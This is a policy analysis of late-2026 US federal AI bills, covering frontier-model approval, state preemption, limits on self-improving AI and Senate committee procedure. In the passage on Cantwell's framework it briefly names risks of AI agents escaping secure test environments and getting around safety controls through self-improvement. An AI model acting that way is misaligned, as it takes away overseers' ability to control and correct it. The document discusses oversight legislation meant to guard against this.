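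In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law to require them at every company. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had asked for something similar at Hawley's hearing. Monitors who had watched a model throughout its training might be able to tell a regulator enough to decide quickly whether to allow its release. They would need protection from the company's pressure, however, and perhaps from the regulator's too.

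Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three, so people who fear a catastrophe may have the opposite objection, that it leaves too much to the companies. Its supporters can reply that it has the best record of attracting Republicans. The July version had three Republican sponsors, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte: Obernolte himself, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His committee is one of the two that received the July bill.

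Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft Anthropic had circulated could be worse than no law, because it could forestall stronger regulation later and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Both Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act would have limited the other ways federal officials can stop a model. A new power to block models can therefore leave the government with less power overall if it replaces export controls and other existing tools.

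### State laws stay in force

The three newer bills treat state laws more as S. 2938 does than as the broader summer bills did. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan's revision therefore drops the July bill's permanent preemption and resolves Bullock's main objection to the June draft.

It also removes what companies and Cruz were supposed to get in return. A company operating in California and New York could face a federal regulator and stricter duties in both states. Maloy gave Republicans a different reason to vote yes, saying the SAFE bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". That should appeal to members who opposed the 2025 moratorium to protect states' powers. It offers nothing to members who want one national rulebook, and any bill will need some of their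 votes to get past a filibuster and a possible veto.

### Limits on AI that does AI research

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would report any signs that AI systems could automate AI development, but the bill would not limit such automation. By late 2026, several members of Congress wanted to monitor automated AI development more closely or restrict it.

They were worried about a feedback loop in which a model that can do AI research helps its developer build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the next. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed for its successor. The first four models would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so the fourth would be ready after 22.5 months instead of 48. Testers would have only six weeks between the third and the fourth. An oversight plan that officials updated once a year, as S. 2938 requires, would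 miss entire generations of models. Real progress may be much less regular, since research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take a fixed time to run.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Office of Representative Whitesides cites the statement as the reason for a bipartisan bill to have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would authorize the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to make these assessments. It would also set requirements for certain memorandums of understanding on AI,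 presumably including agreements like those that give CAISI access to companies' models.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a much stricter bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would make AI that improves itself illegal until the federal government had safeguards in place, and offenders could face criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

A ban needs a precise definition, and self-improvement is hard to define. Few people would call a model self-improving because it fixes a bug in an engineer's training code. The case is less clear if it designs 100 experiments overnight and a researcher chooses the best one in the morning. If the model chooses the best one itself and starts training its successor, most people would call it self-improving. A developer who could go to prison for violating the ban would want to know which of these it covers.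 The definition matters much less in the monitoring bill, where a mistake would at worst lead to a poor report.

Khanna's condition for lifting the ban would also give companies a strong reason to help write the safeguards quickly, and give people who want a permanent ban a reason never to agree that the safeguards are good enough.

Even a clear definition would not help if the law applied too late. A company can use a model for AI research without ever releasing it, so approval before release, the central idea of MONITOR, wouldn't by itself affect this use. The July FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary stop a model used only inside a company, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. SAFE's emergency authority is for serious and immediate dangers. A steady speed-up in research might never look like an immediate danger, even if it left people unable to check the models a year later.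 A rule for automated research would therefore have to apply inside companies and before an emergency. A reasonable start would be to require companies to report how much research their agents do and to have a person approve every large training run.

### The 18-month delay in SAFE

If Trump signed the SAFE draft on March 1, 2027, its 18-month delay would end on September 1, 2028, less than five months before he leaves office, so most of the enforcement would fall to the next president. If frontier abilities spread as fast as Epoch AI expects, the most dangerous ones known at signing could be common before the delay ended.

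The duties in the SAFE draft don't all need the same delay. A new regulator needs time to hire people and design tests, and S. 2938 may allow too little, since its duties could begin before there is a program to join. But California already requires frontier developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, so they could start sending reports to Washington almost immediately. The White House has also set a December 31, 2026, deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Congress could require reporting and outside checks within a few months and keep the longer delay for the new evaluations.

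### Cantwell's framework and an AI committee

Cantwell's plan matters because she may soon decide which AI bills get a markup. She published it on October 7 as a set of principles for legislation and executive action. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable safety standards with help from other agencies. A company couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met those standards.

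This would give S. 2938 a standard that a model can fail, which the bill most obviously lacks. It would also give outside auditors much of the power that officials would have under MONITOR. That could reduce political favoritism, but companies might look for the most lenient auditor unless the government licensed or assigned auditors.

Cantwell's standards would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of human control, automated improvement, and agents that escape secure test environments. Systems that might get around safety controls by improving themselves would receive extra review. Cruz had described the Senate bill in September as one about biological and nuclear threats, so he and Cantwell would have to agree on which risks to cover before they could agree on much else. Cantwell also wants protections for children, support for workers and separate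 standards for open-source models. Those additions could attract groups that had little interest in frontier testing, but they would also give opponents more to object to.

S. 2938 and the whistleblower bill went to different Senate committees. A proposed Senate committee on AI could consider how such bills fit together, and Hawley and Blumenthal, who don't sit on Commerce, might get seats on it.

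The Senate could create such a committee without the House or the president. A permanent one would normally require changing the Senate's standing rules, and ending a filibuster against a rules change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. A select committee needs only a resolution, but it may lack the power to send bills to the floor. Either way, existing chairs would have to give up some control over AI, and the new chair could still decline to schedule a markup.
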